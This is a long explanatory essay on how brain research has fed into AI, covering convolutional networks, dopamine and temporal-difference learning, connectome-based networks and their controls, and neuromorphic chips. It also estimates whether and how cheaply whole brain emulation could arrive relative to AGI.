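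Kunihiko Fukushima turned this proposal into a pattern recogniser called the neocognitron in 1980. One layer of units checks every position in the image for the same small feature. Units in the next layer respond if the feature appears anywhere within a small area, so the network tolerates small shifts. Further pairs of layers repeat the process to detect larger patterns.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Its basic operation, convolution, slides a small grid of weights *w* across the image *x*:

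y(i, j) = f(b + Σ w(m, n) × x(i + m, j + n))

Here *y* is the output at position (i, j), *b* is a constant and *f* is a simple nonlinear function. Because the same weights apply at every position, the network's 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 separate values. LeCun's team found those values by backpropagation, which works out how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly.

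Convolutional networks use only two ideas from biology: looking for the same local features everywhere in an image, and then pooling the results. Their designers had no wiring map, list of cell types or learning rule from the cortex. They also chose to depart from the brain by using the same connection strengths at every position in the image, although a synapse in one part of the visual cortex has no known way to copy the strength of a synapse in another. They trained the networks with backpropagation, which neuroscientists have not found in the brain in the form engineers use.

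The transfer was also slow. Convolutional networks did not take over computer vision until 2012, when one called AlexNet cut the error rate in the ImageNet recognition contest to 15.3 per cent, against 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Hubel and Wiesel had published their main account of the cat's cortex fifty years earlier. Much of the delay was due to a lack of large collections of labelled images and fast enough chips. Developers now have both, so a useful discovery about the brain might spread much faster.

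### Dopamine and reinforcement learning

Many methods of reinforcement learning rely on temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton set out in general form in 1988. The system keeps an estimate *V* of how much future reward to expect from each situation, and after each step it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here *r* is the reward just received, and *γ* discounts later rewards. A positive error means things went better than expected, so the system raises its estimate for the situation it was in.

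Wolfram Schultz, a neuroscientist, had been recording dopamine neurons in monkeys. They fired when the animal received juice unexpectedly. Once the monkey had learned that a light predicted the juice, they fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, their firing dropped. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this is what the equation predicts. Give the juice a value of 1, set *γ* to 1, and suppose that the monkey has learned what the light means:

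| Event | Calculation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Light comes on unexpectedly | 0 + 1 − 0 | +1 |
| Juice arrives as expected | 1 + 0 − 1 | 0 |
| Juice fails to arrive | 0 + 0 − 1 | −1 |

The theory therefore came from computing and was later used to explain the brain. It grew partly out of the psychology of animal learning and partly out of a 1950s program that played draughts. By 1992, a program trained with it was playing backgammon at close to the level of the best humans, and neither program required recordings of dopamine neurons to build.

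In another, more recent example, DeepMind researchers improved reinforcement learning in 2017 by having a system predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of just the average. Three years later, DeepMind and Harvard researchers found signs of a similar scheme in the dopamine neurons of mice. Sam Gershman argued in 2024 that ideas have mostly moved from AI to neuroscience in the standard examples of exchange between the two fields.

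This record weakens the case that AI needs the brain's learning rules, since engineers found one of them independently. But it also shows that the brain uses at least one algorithm that is valuable in machines, and the brain may use others that engineers have not yet found.

### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, takes very little from the brain. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, building on attention, a technique others had used for machine translation. For each word or word fragment, the network computes how relevant every other one available to it is, then combines information from them in proportion. The designers wanted the network to process a whole passage in parallel, which suits the chips used for AI.

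Attention in transformers takes its name from psychology, but the calculation does not come from any known brain circuit. A transformer can use a separate record of every earlier word in its context, sometimes hundreds of thousands of them, and nobody thinks people can do this. Neuroscientists found mathematical similarities between transformers and some models of the hippocampus only after transformers had been invented.

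Transformers take one idea from biology, the artificial neuron of the 1940s and 1950s. That extremely simplified picture of the brain turned out to be among the most useful ideas in the history of computing, which complicates any claim that neuroscience has been unimportant. Decades of more detailed findings have contributed much less.

### A search algorithm from the fly's sense of smell

None of those transfers involved anything like an emulation. The fly's mushroom body, where Minnick's team added learning to their virtual fly, is a closer case. In 2017 Sanjoy Dasgupta, Charles Stevens and Saket Navlakha showed in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* that the fly's smell circuit resembles a method computer scientists use to find similar items in a large collection.

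The usual method, locality-sensitive hashing, gives every item a short tag in such a way that similar items tend to get similar tags. A program can then compare tags instead of the items themselves. The fly does something comparable to a smell:

1. About 50 channels carry the smell from the antennae, with their overall activity adjusted so that a faint smell and a strong one look alike.
2. Each of about 2,000 Kenyon cells adds up the signals from roughly six channels, chosen more or less at random.
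3. An inhibitory neuron silences all but the most active 5 per cent of the cells. The ones still firing are the tag.

Standard hashing mixes all the inputs together and usually produces fewer numbers than it started with, whereas the fly's circuit samples a few inputs at a time and expands 50 numbers into 2,000. Dasgupta and colleagues tested the fly's method on standard collections of images and word data. It found similar items more accurately than the usual hashing method, and sampling only a few inputs cut the computation for that step about twentyfold. In 2021 Yuchen Liang and colleagues adapted the same circuit to learn representations of words from text.

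This is probably the clearest example of engineers getting something new from a specific brain circuit rather than a general principle. The researchers needed to know roughly how many cells there were, how many inputs each received and what inhibited them. They did not need the fly's complete connectome, which appeared seven years later. Biologists had traced the inputs of only 200 Kenyon cells when they concluded in 2013 that the cells sample their inputs almost at random.

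The benefit was modest, however. The comparison was with a hashing method that does not learn from the data. Large search systems often use methods that do, or they link similar items into a network and search along the links. The fly's method became an alternative to these methods but did not replace them.

### Controllers modelled on the worm

Ramin Hasani, Mathias Lechner and colleagues borrowed more directly from the worm *C. elegans*, which backs away when someone taps its dish. Biologists have studied the small circuit behind this response for decades. In *A natural lottery ticket winner* (2020), the group kept the circuit's wiring but searched for new connection strengths, then used it to control simulated machines and park a small robot. The circuit performed about as well as ordinary neural networks, and better on some tasks.

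A second project that year used a network of 19 neurons and 253 synapses to steer a car along a road. The network followed the broad plan of the worm's nervous system, with layers for sensing, intermediate processing, commands and movement, but its individual connections did not come from a worm. A convolutional network processed the camera's images first, and it contained most of the controller's trained values.

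Several members of the group founded Liquid AI in 2023. Its LFM2 language models, released in 2025, consist mainly of short convolutions combined with attention. The idea behind this work began with a worm circuit, but each step toward commercial AI kept less of the worm's biology.

### Putting a fly's connectome to work

Complete fly connectomes make a more direct test possible. Researchers can build an artificial network with the fly's wiring, train it on a task, and compare it with other networks. To test whether the fly's specific connections matter, they usually compare it with a rewired version, as Minnick's team did. A program repeatedly picks two connections, from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their targets, so that A connects to D and C to B. Every neuron keeps the same number of inputs and outputs.

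The boldest claims came from a test without this control. *Biological Processing Units* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used the wiring of a fly larva (about 3,000 neurons and 65,000 connections) as a fixed core and trained only the layers leading into and out of it. The system classified small pictures somewhat better than a network with a fixed random core. Another version, trained on 10,000 chess games, solved about 60 per cent of chess puzzles, which the paper described as "nearly 10x better than any size transformer".

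But in the chess system, a trained two-layer network processed the board before the fly's wiring received anything. Its input already listed the possible moves and marked captures and defended pieces. Without a comparison version that used rewired or random connections, nobody can tell how much the fly's wiring contributed. Four of the researchers had commercial ties, three to a company called Pomegranate Intelligence and one to Catalio Capital Management, an investment firm.

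Four later projects included a rewired or randomised version:

- Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, used an adult fly's wiring to control a simulated fly's body. The network first learned to imitate an ordinary neural network that could already walk and fly, then improved by trial and error.
- Cho, Kang and Kim (2026), in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks*, gave the wiring of a male fly's whole central nervous system two tasks that no fly faces. One was adding numbers with a total of up to 100. The other was matching descriptions, written with a 100-word vocabulary, to the order of two sensations on a fly's legs.
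- Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, connected a model of the fly's eye to its brain wiring and trained it to recognise colours and shapes and to compare numbers of dots.
- Kuklev (2026), in *What Survives on Real Drawings*, took Lappalainen's model of the fly's visual system, already trained to detect motion, and used it to match the hatching patterns that mark materials on architectural drawings.

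| Test | Fly wiring | Rewired or randomised | Another kind of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu: classifying small colour pictures | 58% | Not tested | 52% |
| Jin: error in direction during fast turns | 8.3° | 13.6° | 13.9° |
| Cho: addition | 92.8% | 67.9% | Not reported |
| Cho: order of sensations | 61.6% | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Correig-Fraga: circles and stars | 64% | 70% with no limit on wire length | Not reported |
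| Kuklev: matching hatching | 83.5% | 27 to 36 points lower, on separate drawings | 97 to 98% |

The fly's wiring often did better than the rewired version. The result from Cho and colleagues is the most surprising, because flies did not evolve to do addition. Their rewiring kept only about 0.6 per cent of the original connections. In a further test of the language task, the real wiring scored 71 per cent, and none of 20 rewired networks exceeded 59 per cent.

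The benefit may come from a general feature of the wiring that a designer could add without copying a fly's brain. In the real network, about 30 per cent of connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, compared with 0.5 per cent after rewiring. Cho and colleagues have not yet tested a random network with the same proportion of two-way connections. Their network also omits whether each synapse excites or inhibits, so it is far from an emulation.

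### Whether fly wiring beats ordinary AI

Outperforming a scrambled fly network is a low standard for AI. The other networks in the table are mostly weak competitors. The one that scored 8.7 per cent on the language task did worse than chance (16.7 per cent), so it had evidently failed to learn the task. Jin's controller beat an ordinary network with more trainable values, but the movements it learned from had also come from an ordinary network.

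Kuklev's comparison was stricter, because every model received the same signals from 721 simulated light receptors. A trained convolutional network with only 5,888 adjustable values scored 97 per cent, well above the fly model. Kuklev then skipped the fly's circuit and matched patterns using the receptor signals alone, which scored 89.4 per cent, about 6 points above the result with the circuit. Rewiring badly damaged the model, so its connections mattered, but the circuit's output was no improvement on the raw receptor signals.

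The fly model did better on messy data. In a test of finding walls on 14 real architectural sheets, a version with 1,876 trained values had an average precision of 0.505, against 0.415 for a convolutional network about 200 times larger. Both scores are low and the sample is small. Kuklev attributed a similar result on scanned drawings to the fact that nobody had fitted the fly model to the look of clean drawings.

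The shape test suggests why evolved wiring might not be ideal for computers. Correig-Fraga and colleagues found that the fly's wiring performed best among networks whose connections were as short as the fly's, but a network free to make long connections scored higher. Long axons use an animal's energy and take up space, whereas in a program, connecting distant neurons takes about the same resources as connecting neighbours. A copied connectome therefore includes compromises that an AI developer has less reason to make.

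*From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes a family of image recognisers based on principles from the fly's visual wiring. The versions its developers measured need more arithmetic than ResNet18, a small standard network from 2015, and the developers have not yet tested which of the fly-derived parts help.

### How the comparison can mislead

Even a comparison with a rewired control network can unfairly favour the fly's real wiring. This happens if researchers choose the values missing from the connectome to suit the real wiring and then use the same values in the rewired network.

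*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026) showed how large this effect can be in Lappalainen's model. When a network with the real wiring and a random network both started with values already trained on the real connectome, their errors after five training steps were 0.514 and 0.698, respectively. When both started from the same random values, the difference disappeared. A rewired network that preserved each neuron's number of connections also did about as well as the real one.

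Dhiman's test stopped after at most ten training steps, which is too few to settle the matter. The rewiring was also mild. It made 250,000 swaps among 1.5 million connections, and each swap changes two, so at least two-thirds of the connections stayed as they were.

Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, compared three ways of choosing the unknown values in a model of the fly's mushroom body. Each network had to learn which of 60 smells were good or bad:

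| How Liu chose the values | Advantage of the real Kenyon-cell output wiring |
|---|---|
| Tune them on the real wiring, then reuse them | +9 points |
| Tune them separately for each wiring | +9 points |
| Tune separately, but allow only values consistent with measurements from flies | −9 points |

The reversal depended on which type of Kenyon cell was active. At the proportion that experiments suggest, the model with the fly's real wiring could not learn at all, so something was wrong or missing in the model. The reversal therefore does not show that the wiring is bad for flies.

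Keeping the dopamine signals for reward separate from those for punishment was the one advantage that held up under every method, improving learning by 22 to 40 points. A programmer could use that principle without copying any of the brain's connections. Liu also notes that Minnick's team gave their rewired fly the same settings as the real one, so their otherwise impressive navigation result has not yet passed the stricter tests.

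*Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) compares fly wiring with random wiring as a starting point for simulated evolution, and finds that whether fly wiring is better depends on how the random control treats the connections to senses and muscles.

These experiments test only a small part of the spill-over argument. All of them trained their networks with ordinary machine learning methods, except Liu's, which used a rule from earlier fly research. They therefore show what AI might gain from the brain's wiring, the part that Byrnes expected to be least useful, but provide little evidence about what it might gain from the cortex's learning rules.

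### Neuromorphic hardware

Engineers have also used ideas from the brain to design chips, with more success in saving energy than in improving AI. Hala Point, Intel's machine at Sandia, contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and draws at most 2,600 watts. Intel gives its top speed as 20 quadrillion operations a second on ordinary neural networks, roughly what ten H100s can do at 8-bit precision. Ten H100s would draw up to 7,000 watts, so Hala Point looks efficient, but it is far smaller than the systems AI companies use to train their leading models, which contain tens or hundreds of thousands of chips like the H100.

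SpiNNaker2, developed mainly at the Technical University of Dresden, is more flexible because each chip has 152 small processors that can run either spiking networks or ordinary programs. In 2025 Sandia installed a machine with about 175,000 of these processors, and SpiNNcloud, a Dresden company, sells larger machines.

Both kinds of chip can run language models, but only small ones so far. In 2025 researchers adapted a model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2, choosing one designed to avoid the large matrix multiplications that transformers depend on. They estimated that it could produce text up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small GPU, using half the energy. Leading models are hundreds or thousands of times larger.

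Spiking networks are also awkward to train. Backpropagation depends on calculating how a slight change in a weight would change the output, but a slight change usually leaves a spike unchanged or else adds or removes it entirely. Engineers get round this by treating the spike as a smooth curve during training, which works but is only an approximation. Neuromorphic chips are promising for devices that need to save power, such as sensors and robots, but they do not yet run AI that competes with the best models on GPUs.

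### Companies looking for the brain's algorithms

So far, the people who brought brain research into AI have mostly used whatever neuroscientists happened to publish. Flourish, the company named in the 2026 version of the spill-over argument, plans to look deliberately for what is useful. Its co-founder Thomas Reardon previously led work on Meta's Neural Band, a wristband for controlling devices, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Bringing Brains to AI Aims for $2.5 Billion Valuation* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) put the company's value at $2.5 billion in June. About a fifth of the funding round came from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and other investors included Alphabet's GV and Catalio, the firm where one of Yu's co-authors works.

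Flourish wants AI that uses less power. It also wants AI that can keep learning after training, according to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, on the French technology site Developpez. The company employs neuroscientists and AI researchers and runs its own biological experiments. It estimates that a server graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a human brain. That is close to the ratio between an H100's 700 watts and the brain's roughly 20, but it does not account for how much useful work each does.

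Flourish is not trying to emulate a brain, so if it succeeds, neuromorphic AI could arrive without any emulation programme. Its investors consider the brain's algorithms worth looking for, but they have no special knowledge of whether anyone can find them.

Jeff Hawkins founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the neocortex learns and build machines on the same principles. The work continues in the Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit whose system learns to recognise objects by moving a sensor over them. After two decades, the work has produced interesting prototypes but nothing that competes with mainstream AI, so a company that expects quick results may be disappointed. The Allen Institute's neural dynamics programme has a related scientific aim of "revealing the brain's hidden algorithms".

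The work closest to extracting a learning rule from a connectome may be a study of the elephantnose fish, led by Columbia University with help from Google. This fish senses its surroundings with electric pulses, and part of its hindbrain learns to predict the sensations its own pulses cause, so the fish can ignore them. The team mapped this circuit and combined the map with other data to model how it learns. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* calls the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. Biologists already knew a great deal about what the circuit does and how its synapses change, and they don't yet know these things about the human cortex in the same detail.

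### Would $100 million bring AI forward by a day?

A rough calculation from 2026, made with the help of an AI model, uses the historical record to estimate how much emulation research would speed up AI. It multiplies neuroscience's share of the credit for progress in AI by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience spending that $100 million represents.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
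| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| $100 million as a share of a year's spending | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time by which AI arrives sooner | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The central figure is 0.03 × 0.07 × 365 days, or about 0.8 days. It does not depend on when advanced AI would otherwise arrive. If AI would take twice as long to arrive, neuroscience has twice as much time to contribute, but $100 million is half as large a share of the total spent on neuroscience by then.

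The 3 per cent estimate is based partly on a list of 20 innovations in AI. Neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the neural network and the convolutional network. It had a weak connection to five, including temporal-difference learning and attention, and none to the other 13, including backpropagation and the transformer. The list treats every innovation as equally important, so the neural network counts no more than a minor training trick. The estimate is also based on spending. AI companies and researchers spend $100–200 billion a year on research and development, about 50 times the $2–4 billion that goes to neuroscience relevant to computation.

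The second fraction uses a different figure for that neuroscience, $1–2 billion a year. Using $2–4 billion in both places would roughly halve the result, while using the $0.5 billion that *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* gives for basic neuroscience would raise it to about two days. These changes would make little difference to anyone's plans, since they shift the result by a few days at most.

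A more serious problem is that the estimate assumes a dollar spent on emulation helps AI as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. Work on the brain's update rules might help AI more than average, while mapping and scanning might help less. The estimate also covers only $100 million of spending, about what Schons expects an emulated insect to cost. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, the $10 billion at the bottom of his range for a human emulation would bring AI forward by about 11 weeks.

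An average also hides how uneven the outcomes would be. The estimate's author considers zero the most likely contribution from neuroscience, and separately allows a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that speeds up AI by five years. That chance averages out to one year per decade, the 10 per cent in the "High" column. If an emulation project had a 1 per cent chance of making such a discovery, the expected acceleration would be 18 days, but the actual acceleration would be either five years or, with 99 per cent probability, nothing.

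## AI built without copying the brain, and what it does to the order of arrival

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom thought that people could reach emulation by extending existing technology, whereas nobody could measure how far AI was from success. Most of the later debate about the order of arrival compared emulation with neuromorphic AI. De novo AI, which copies no brain, has since moved ahead of both.

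AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. By the summer of 2026, language models had also produced new results in mathematics. In the comments on his post *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Steven Byrnes mentions their work on the unit distance conjecture in geometry and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra.

AGI looks much closer than a human emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. It also reports that the median date in the largest recent survey of AI researchers was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey from the previous year. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, and the typical neuroscientist's estimate is 2125.

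### How AGI would change the date of emulation

These forecasts mostly treat the two technologies separately, but AGI could also speed up work on emulation. If people wanted an emulation and paid for it, the date would be roughly

T_emulation = min(T_unaided, T_AGI + lag)

Here T_unaided is when people would achieve whole brain emulation without AGI, and the lag is how long it would take once AGI arrives. If T_unaided is 2065, AGI arrives in 2032 and the lag is two years, emulation would arrive in 2034, after AGI but 31 years earlier than without it.

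*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates this lag by separating the digital work from the physical work. Very capable AI could trace neurons and correct the errors almost for free, which would remove the largest cost of mapping a brain. It could also choose the most informative experiments and write better simulation software. But it could not make neurons mature faster or hurry the chemistry that prepares tissue for a microscope. The estimated times for the remaining work are:

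| Stage | Physical work | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | Growing neurons, stimulating them and measuring how they change | 3 to 12 months |
| Testing on mice | Scanning at least one mouse brain and comparing the emulation's behaviour with the animal's | 2 to 4 months |
| Scanning a human brain | Preparing, staining and imaging the tissue | 2 to 4 months |

These stages would take 7 to 20 months if done one after another. The memo's author thinks six months is possible if everything works the first time and the project spends around $10 billion on equipment, but that it would more realistically take over a year. A careful team might also want to emulate a monkey before a person.

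All of these times are guesses, and the time for the update rules is the least certain. Each batch of neurons needs one to three months to mature. Technicians then stimulate the cells, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure their molecules. This destroys the cells, so following a change over several hours requires many cells. A million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what an emulation needs. Simulating the molecules instead now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as a laboratory experiment, but AI could make the software more efficient.

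The estimated time for the human scan also looks optimistic. Even a microscope that combined the best speed and resolution of today's separate machines would need 16,000 years to do the job, so finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000 of them. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable instruments a year. The author expects factories to build the rest while other teams work out the update rules, and argues that the instruments are fairly simple. That may be right, but a shortage of cameras or lasers could add years.

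Superintelligent AI might also invent a faster way to scan. The author doubts it, because a scan has to extract petabytes of information from features about 15 nanometres across, spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue. But the author admits not having searched thoroughly for alternatives, and it is hard to rule out what a much more intelligent system could invent.

### Whether early work would shorten the lag

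Byrnes proposed mapping human brains early so that emulation could follow soon after brain-like AGI. He assumes that mapping would otherwise take many years. If AGI could scan a human brain in a few months, an early map would save only those months, and only if it recorded the right molecules.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would shorten the lag by about 0.3 months, or nine days. The estimate is nearly the same whether AGI is 3 or 10 years away. With more time, the field would produce more work that was still useful after AGI, but the $100 million would be a smaller share of total spending.

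These are the author's guesses, and they depend on AGI doing in months what human researchers have not done in decades. If the update rules require long experiments on living animals, early work could save much more time. Ten years spent learning which molecules matter would remove the main reason to repeat the human scan.

### The cost of an hour of emulation

An emulation also has to compete with people and AI for work. The memo's central estimate is that it would run on 20,000 H100 chips, each of which costs about $2 an hour to rent:

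20,000 × $2 = $40,000 per hour

This figure assumes that the builders could safely delete many of the weakest synapses. If they couldn't, an emulation would need about 40,000 to 60,000 chips and cost $80,000 to $120,000 an hour.

The model could probably run up to five times as fast as a living brain. It updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one update before starting the next. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and need 11 microseconds to update them. At five times the brain's speed, each chip would have 20 microseconds per update, which leaves some time for sending spikes to other chips. At ten times, it would have only 10 microseconds, less than the 11 it needs for the arithmetic.

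An hour of emulated work would therefore cost from $8,000 at the highest speed to $40,000 at human speed. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so the emulation would cost 40 to 200 times as much.

The cost difference between an emulation and AI is much greater. A 2,000-word document takes about 3,000 tokens, the word fragments that AI companies charge for, and would cost 3 to 9 cents at $10 to $30 per million tokens. An emulation that needed two hours of thinking to write the same document would cost $16,000 to $80,000. If the AI reasoned at length first and used a hundred times as many tokens, the document would still cost no more than $9. The 20,000 chips could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once.

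If the cost of computing halved every two years, the cost of an emulation would fall to the professional's $200 after about 11 to 15 years. But AI would get cheaper too, so emulations would not catch up with it this way.

### Compressed emulations

A better hope is to reduce the computing that the emulation itself needs. Carlsmith estimates that matching the brain's abilities would take 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which about 15 H100s could provide for $30 an hour. If someone could compress an emulation that far, an emulated professional would cost much less than a living one.

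The obvious method is to distil the emulation into a smaller network. If developers could copy the brain region by region, using the spikes that enter and leave each region, they would get far more information from each hour of running the full emulation than if they could train the smaller network only on the emulation's outward behaviour.

The memo's author guesses that distillation could capture how a person responds over the next few seconds, at a small cost compared with making the emulation. Distillation is less likely to capture how someone's memories and beliefs change over years, because the full emulation might have to live through those years to provide examples. At five times human speed, ten years of experience would take two years and cost about $700 million.

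That isn't necessarily prohibitive, since developers would pay it once and could then run many copies. Spread over 100 million hours of work, it would add $7 an hour. It would be harder to check that the compressed version still behaved like the person in situations that never arose during training. A network trained only to match outward behaviour would also be a simulation rather than an emulation.

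Even a cheap, accurate copy of a person's brain would have to do everything that brain does, including much that is irrelevant to the job. AI developers can leave the irrelevant parts out. Compression could plausibly make emulations cheaper than people, but it would be surprising if it made them cheaper than AI designed for the same work. The exception is work that needs a particular person's judgement or memories.

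### Byrnes's forecast of brain-like AGI

The case for AI first usually assumes that today's methods, or something close to them, will lead to AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues instead that large language models will level off and that a different kind of AI, modelled on the brain's learning algorithm, will reach AGI and then quickly surpass people. By the usual definition, this would be neuromorphic AI.

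Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units and, he believes, starts life nearly blank. The human genome is too small to specify skills like farming or rocket design, and people acquired both without any change to the brain's basic design. He concludes that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the other half of his theory, a mostly hardwired "steering subsystem" that sets the goals and rewards for this learning.

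Language models get most of their ability by imitating human text. Byrnes thinks this makes them capable quickly but dependent on ideas people have already had. One of his tests for AGI is whether AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue with no human help.

In June 2025 he put the arrival of the new kind of AI at "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or between 2030 and 2050, while stressing that nobody knows. His other guesses are more unusual:

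- One gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train it.
- Training would take a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4, a leading language model of 2023. That is about 2 × 10²² operations, which ten H100s at full speed could finish in about three weeks.
- Once the method did anything impressive, developers would need at most about 30 person-years of work to reach superintelligence, and it would take them no more than two years.

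If he is right, neuromorphic AI would need far less hardware than emulation. It would run the brain's algorithm directly on a chip, whereas an emulation would need thousands of chips to calculate what each cell does. He asserts these hardware figures in the post and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons.

One critic of the post accepts that a new method could appear but expects a slower transition. Developers would have weak versions first, which they could combine with language models or run in the huge data centres that already exist. This would give them very useful systems well before the method was efficient enough to run on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs also took years to go from matching good human players to far surpassing them. The critic is persuasive about the speed, but a slower transition would not help emulation much, because neuromorphic AI would still arrive first.

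### Byrnes's position in 2026

Byrnes has not changed his mind about language models. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, from March 2026, describes a thought experiment in which developers train a language model on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then give it several textbooks on the subject. Byrnes predicts that the model could not extend the ideas in them.

A human student could learn linear algebra in weeks or months. As she learns what a matrix is, her synapses change, and she starts to understand sentences about eigenvectors. A language model's weights stay fixed while it reads, so it has to interpret the unfamiliar text again through the same limited number of layers each time it produces a token. Byrnes argues that the model's own notes wouldn't help, because they would be more text about concepts it doesn't understand.

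Other researchers disagreed in the comments. One argued that the model could write explanations suited to how it processes text, so that its early layers could represent an idea quickly and its later layers could build on it. Reinforcement learning might teach it to do this well. AI research may also need few ideas as foreign as linear algebra would be to this model, in which case language models could automate it despite the weakness. Another commenter pointed to February 2026 work by the company Sakana, which trained one network to turn a document directly into changes to another network's weights. Byrnes replied that this was not what he meant by real continual learning.

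Nobody has tried the experiment. It would be expensive because it requires training a capable model from scratch on filtered text, but it is one of the few tests that could distinguish between the two views.

In July 2026, in the comments on *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, Byrnes wrote that people can do a kind of "figuring things out" that language models cannot, "not now and not ever". He thought AI's recent results in mathematics fitted this view, because mathematicians could quickly understand AI's work on the unit distance conjecture using concepts they already had. By comparison, the program AlphaZero had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of chess and Go after at most three days of training.

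By his account, mathematicians were still puzzled about how AI had reached its answer on the Jacobian conjecture, because its developers had not released its reasoning. Even that result would not refute Byrnes's claim, because a famous problem may be solved by combining known ideas in a new way. But Byrnes also said he finds it hard to turn his claim into predictions about what future language models will do. The claim is therefore compatible with almost any single result, so it gives little reason to expect progress to stop soon.

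His forecast about research looks weaker. In 2025 he expected language models to remain ordinary productivity tools, like a search engine or a programming library, but some already do more than that, producing new mathematics and finishing a day's programming. If language models do AI research largely by themselves, they might discover the brain's learning algorithm, or a better one, before people do, and neuromorphic AI would then be a product of de novo AI.

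### How long a new method might take

Suppose that Byrnes is right that AGI requires a new kind of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that it could still arrive soon. The argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for *t* years will probably last about as long again. In one common form:

chance of still waiting after *x* more years = t ÷ (t + x)

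Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the chance of waiting at least three more years for an equally important advance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75 per cent. The same calculation for modern deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, gives:

| Size of the advance needed | 25 per cent chance by | 50 per cent chance by |
|---|---|---|
| As big as the transformer | 2029 | 2035 |
| As big as deep learning | 2031 | 2042 |

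All four dates are earlier than Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. The four dates are crude because they depend on which past advances someone counts, and because the next big advance might not be the one AGI needs. The post's better argument is that companies already have the computers to scale up a promising method as soon as somebody finds it.

The new method need not come from brain research either. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long wanted an alternative to language models. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, his design predicts abstract summaries of data instead of individual words or pixels. It is only loosely inspired by the brain, so it could succeed without a connectome or any new measurements of neurons.

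### If governments paused AI

A pause in AI development could give researchers time to develop useful emulations, but it would be hard to choose when to begin. Pausing too early would deprive them of the AI that was supposed to cut the work from decades to about a year. AI would already do most of what people wanted emulations for if the pause came too late.

The pause would also have to last long enough. Suppose that it has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, and that an emulation takes *T* months. Finishing Δ months sooner makes the difference only if the pause would have collapsed in those last Δ months. The chance of that is about

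h × Δ × e^(−hT)

which is highest when *h* is 1/T. With an emulation that takes 12 months and a saving of 0.3 months, the chance is 0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12), or 0.9 per cent at most. The memo's author also gives only a 1 per cent chance that emulations would be useful for safety and that countries would agree on such a pause. Both halves of that estimate are guesses of 10 per cent.

Byrnes's forecast also suggests that a pause on AI would be hard to enforce fully. Governments could enforce limits on giant data centres, but if ten ordinary AI chips were enough to train brain-like AGI, tens of thousands of groups could do it. A pause might then stop de novo AI but not neuromorphic AI, and emulation research could supply some of the ideas that neuromorphic AI still lacks.

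### Uses that would remain if AI came first

Schons became interested in emulation because he hoped it could make AI safer. He is now less certain of that, given how fast AI is moving, and sees more value in emulation as a scientific instrument. In a working emulation, researchers could record every neuron, switch any of them off and rerun the experiment from exactly the same state, which they cannot do with a living brain. Such experiments might help them find out how the way neurons fire relates to personality and consciousness. A laboratory might reasonably pay $40,000 for an hour of this work, even though no employer would pay that for office work.

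Researchers could try some medical treatments on an emulation before giving them to people, and Schons mentions mental health as a promising area. Many antidepressants take weeks to work, so a model with frozen weights, or one that left out serotonin, could not show whether a new drug was likely to help.

AI is no substitute for emulation to someone who wants to survive as an emulation. They also have less reason to care which technology comes first, because a preserved brain can be stored until long after AGI arrives if chemical preservation keeps the necessary details. AGI might also shorten the wait.

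The person being emulated needs the emulation to be accurate, and commercial pressure might not ensure that. An emulation with slightly wrong update rules might resemble the original person after years on an unfamiliar drug. It could have the right memories and manner of speaking on its first day, then slowly become someone else.
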